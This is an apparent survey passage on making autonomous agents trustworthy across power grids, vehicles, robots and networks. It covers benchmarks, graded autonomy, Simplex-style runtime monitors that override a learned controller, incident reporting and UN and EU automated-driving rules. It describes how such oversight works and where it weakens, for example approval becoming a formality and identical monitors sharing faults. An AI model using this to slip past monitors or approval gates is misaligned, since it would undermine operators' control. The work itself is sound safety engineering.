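| Time to react | Fractions of a second after a fault, minutes for many overloads | Often less than a second | Fractions of a second near people, longer for a dropped part | Minutes or more for a planned change |
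| Can someone undo a mistake? | Switching, yes; a blackout, no | A wrong turn, yes; a collision, no | A dropped part, usually; an injury, no | Usually, if the old settings still exist and the equipment is reachable |
| Who can check the result? | A solver and an engineer, often before the action | Nobody, before most actions | A camera or worker, after the action | Automatic tests and an engineer, before and after |
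| Service data | Recordings of disturbances, but very little on agents in control | Over 270 million driverless miles at Waymo alone | A few company reports | Detailed accounts of outages, but no long record of language-model agents on live networks |

These differences affect which safeguards are practical. A grid or network operator can often have someone check a change before it takes effect, but a car has to brake before anyone could approve it. Vehicles do have enough service data for regulators to compare crash rates.

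The time available also varies within a sector. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes a design for mine control rooms that leaves millisecond control to conventional equipment. Language-model agents answer operators' questions within minutes and may not take destructive action without a person's approval. The design reports response time as a median and a high percentile, such as the 95th, but guarantees no upper limit. One answer in 20 may therefore exceed the 95th percentile by any amount, which is acceptable for advice to a dispatcher but not for a car's brakes. Guerin and colleagues found no existing evaluation framework that covers response time, safety, audit records and cost per decision together.

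### One problem seen from four sides

Al-Refai and colleagues argue that researchers in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks share the problem of making agents trustworthy, but have mistaken it for a separate problem in each field. In all four, an agent goes through the same steps, from observing and planning to acting and keeping a record. The main danger arises when an interpretation becomes an action. In a grid this happens when a solver's result leads to a command, in a car or robot when a plan becomes movement, and in a network when a request becomes a setting.

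Al-Refai and colleagues observe that the four fields have arrived at similar safeguards. Software that engineers can verify, rather than a language model, performs calculations and issues commands. Systems can return to an earlier state after an error, and the most credible systems have limited autonomy. Al-Refai and colleagues consider the agreement on limited autonomy their strongest evidence, because they regard the four communities as independent. The fields also share weaknesses, including too few tests under rare conditions and incomplete records of why an agent acted.

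They conclude that all four fields need a common framework that, like aviation's, sets stricter levels of assurance where failures would do more harm. They also propose a shared test program that injects faults and corrupts data, with each sector adding its own module.

The eight cases support much of this. Each of the seven causes occurred in at least two sectors, and some failures resemble each other closely. An AWS program applied a plan that had become outdated since the program checked it, and Cruise's software chose its response to a crash based on a position recorded just before the impact. A shared test program could check for this kind of mistake in any sector by changing the situation between an agent's last observation and its action.

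The evidence for limited autonomy is weaker than Al-Refai and colleagues suggest. Researchers in these fields use many of the same language models and borrow each other's methods, so their agreement is not fully independent. Robotaxis and AWS's DNS automation also act without a person approving each step, though within limits such as a set of approved streets or a single type of record. The cases therefore support limiting where and how a system may act, but do not show that a person must approve every action.

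The solar plants and the AWS automation contained no language model or learned controller, yet they failed for some of the same reasons as the agents. The problem therefore seems to affect automation in general, so methods from older industries may be useful here. None of the eight cases involves high-performance computing, so they cannot be used to test that part of the argument.

A common framework is also unlikely to produce a single trust score that works everywhere. Even within the network sector, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best at configuring networks in one benchmark and worst at finding their faults in another. Apart from dedicated evaluation frameworks, no system in the survey scored strongly on more than two or three of five aspects of trust, and the missing aspects depended more on the sector than on the system's architecture. These ratings are judgements made in the survey itself.

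Al-Refai and colleagues point out that test results for a grid agent and a drone have no common unit of evidence. Failures per independent trial could serve as one, but a trial might be a mile, a week or a car part, and the harm from one failure varies enormously. The sectors can share methods such as fault injection and repeated runs, but each needs its own engineers to decide which faults to inject and how serious the results are.

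### The case for benchmarks

Much criticism of benchmarks ignores how bad the alternatives are. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. It explains that simulation lets developers repeat rare and dangerous situations cheaply and run many of them at once. Testing on public roads exposes other people to the failures that testers hope to find. Road driving could have shown Cruise how its cars respond to a person lying under them only after someone had been run over.

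Benchmarks often rank systems correctly, as RoboWorld did for robot policies and NAVSIM largely did for driving planners, so developers can use them to choose which versions to try on real machines.

A failure on a benchmark can be informative even when a success is not. If a planner hits a stopped car in simulation, engineers should find out why before it drives on a road. The fault may be in the simulator, but checking is much better than risking a real crash. Researchers have also used new benchmarks to expose faults in old ones, for example by moving the camera in LIBERO's robot tasks.

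This defence of benchmarks is convincing for comparing systems and rejecting bad ones, but less so when an operator has to approve a system, because the best of eight may still fail too often. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a simulator easier than reality creates false confidence, while other errors raise false alarms that waste engineers' time. Only 61 of the 235 studies reported more than one kind of measure, such as both the accuracy of sensor images and the car's behaviour. Making simulated images more realistic does not by itself show that a simulated test and a real one would have the same outcome.

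### Better tests before service

One way to address scores that measure the wrong thing is to have a separate program judge the agent using checks the agent cannot see. *ADMITBench* (2026) applies this to industrial advice. A language model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator determines whether the action is admissible and, if not, names the first requirement it failed. An engineer can then see whether the proposal was, for example, incomplete or dangerous. Such checks cover only written requirements, so they can still miss unwanted network traffic or a false statement to a customer.

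Tests under changed conditions help when a benchmark leaves out conditions or when a system's own actions cause errors to build up. Turning a simulated car by 4 degrees revealed a weakness that did not appear in tests from the human driver's position. But testers cannot try every combination of changes. Seven kinds of change with five settings each give 5^7 = 78,125 combinations, which would take 54 days to run once each at one minute per run. People who know the work are in the best position to choose the important combinations.

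### Working alongside operators

An agent can also receive live data and make recommendations while operators remain in control. This exposes it to real conditions at little risk. If a grid agent made ten independent recommendations a day for a year and a reliable check found none of them dangerous, the rule of three would put the rate of dangerous recommendations below about one in 1,200.

Running an agent alongside operators is an open-loop test, however, so it has the same weakness as scoring driving software on recordings. Disagreements between the agent and the operator are also hard to score, since either may be wrong.

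Staged authority, which Al-Refai and colleagues call graded autonomy, addresses part of this. An agent first advises, then acts with approval, and later acts alone within fixed limits. It loses that authority as soon as it leaves the conditions in which engineers validated it. A network agent that began by tracing traffic might eventually make a few reversible changes by itself.

The early stages limit the damage from unknown faults, but they can miss faults that appear only at scale. Waymo's requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights worked while its service was small but created a backlog once the fleet had grown. Approval can also become a formality after a person has accepted hundreds of good proposals in a row. After a major update, the agent should go back to an earlier stage or run on a small part of the fleet first.

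### Monitors that can override a controller

Testing cannot cover everything a system will meet, so *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends adding protection that works while the system is running. The best-known method is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for trying out new controllers safely. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that does the normal work but that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller that can bring the system out of danger, and a monitor that switches control between them.

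Take a warehouse cart that a neural network steers towards a wall. The safe controller can only brake. Before each step, the monitor has to make sure that the cart could still stop in time if the next step went badly. If the cart keeps its speed v until the next check t seconds later and then brakes with deceleration a, the distance d to the wall must satisfy

d ≥ v × t + v² / (2 × a)

At 2 metres per second, with a check every 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the cart needs 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 metres to stop. While it has more than that, the network controls the cart. Otherwise the monitor applies the brakes.

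If engineers can prove only half that braking power, perhaps because the floor may be wet, the distance rises to 4.2 metres and the safe controller takes over from the network much earlier. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) makes the general point that the region in which engineers can certify the safe controller limits the main controller's freedom. Its system for mobile robots switches between several safe controllers to enlarge that region. The system remained safe in tests with injected faults, and the monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, less than a tenth of the time between control steps.

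A monitor like this could also solve the problem of software updates. The safety argument would apply to the monitor and the safe controller, so developers could retrain or replace the main controller without redoing that argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that this works only under certain conditions, and that a common way of certifying such systems violates them.

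The cases also show that the monitor must have accurate information and the fallback must be safe. After the Cruise crash, the software had the wrong location for the woman, so a monitor using the same location could have made the same mistake. The car's harmful movement was itself a fallback. Al-Refai and colleagues warn against relying on a low-level safeguard without measuring how much risk remains.

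A fallback can also protect one unit while endangering the whole system. The solar plants' protective functions worked much like a Simplex monitor, and they protected the inverters but harmed the grid. AWS's health checks likewise removed capacity that customers needed. Engineers therefore have to test what happens when hundreds of monitors intervene at once.

Identical monitors may also share a fault. According to *GURU* (2026), experience with digital controls in nuclear plants shows that the main common-cause concern is software faults present in every copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that duplicating a learned component gives little protection against faults in its design. Developing two complete driving systems would be very expensive, but a monitor with its own sensors and independently written software would cost less.

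Networks need a slightly different arrangement because an agent managing a cloud service makes separate changes, whereas a robot's controller makes continuous corrections. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) therefore places a check before each change. Ordinary software can reliably check an agent's permissions, but judging whether a change matches what the operator meant requires interpretation, and the paper treats that part of the check as probabilistic.

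### Reporting after deployment

Reports from service can reveal failures from any of the seven causes, including failures that nobody thought to test for. Their main weakness is that they come only after a failure has happened. Operators also need to act on them to prevent repeat failures. Most of the solar sites that failed in June 2022 had already failed a year earlier.

Reporting rules must cover failures that don't lead to accidents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that the US road safety regulator requires prompt reports of certain crashes involving automated vehicles. None of Waymo's autumn closed-lane incidents involved a crash, so a rule limited to crashes would have missed them. Reports should also include the number of opportunities for failure, such as how many closed lanes the cars encountered.

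### ISO 21448 and the United Nations rules

ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, brings several of these remedies together for road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse by people, and complements ISO 26262, which deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics. The standard classifies situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets their acceptance criteria. They have to justify these criteria themselves, because the standard does not set one failure rate for all vehicles.

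Known and unknown hazards can be difficult to separate, because a known hazard, such as construction on the freeways where Waymo operates, may include many situations that nobody has tested.

The United Nations (UN) rules are newer and more specific. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving with the same technical requirements. One is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including Japan and the members of the European Union. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which the United States, China and others voted to establish on 24 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026). The second is a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and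 GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The first regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave its expected start as about a month after the vote. But a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect after that, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object.

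Under both sets of rules, a manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a safety case, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. After approval, it must monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This approach lets authorities ask about hazards that no standard test includes, but the result then depends heavily on how well they examine the manufacturer's argument. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

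### How a manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible

The UN rules require virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria. An amendment from June 2026 also requires manufacturers to document the scope and identify the limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026).

A European Union law from 2022 on approving driverless vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, explains in more detail how a manufacturer can show credibility. It asks what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and calculations are correct, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's operational design domain. The manufacturer must then

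- choose measures, such as speed or the moment of braking, and compare simulated with real results
- justify the difference that it considers acceptable for the purpose of the test
- find out which inputs affect the results most, and how uncertain they are
- keep a record of which simulator version produced each result.

The outcome is a description of the conditions in which the simulator's results may count, not a general certificate. A simulator validated for braking on dry roads, for example, would need new evidence before its results on ice could support an approval. This is sensible because the same simulator can be good enough for one purpose and misleading for another. Approval cannot rest on simulation alone, and the authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests.

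*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises the European rules as general and qualitative. It also objects that credibility frameworks, including the European one, assess single models, although a driving simulator combines models of sensors, vehicles and traffic. Each model may be acceptable alone, but their errors can add up. The rules do cover the complete set of tools, but they let the manufacturer choose how to validate it.

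The minimum physical tests include road works marked by cones and officers who signal a car to stop, two situations that Waymo's cars mishandled in the United States in 2026. The tests must also confirm that a car does not block traffic with too many fallback stops. But the listed scenarios test one automated vehicle at a time, so they would not reveal an overload of remote staff like the one in San Francisco.
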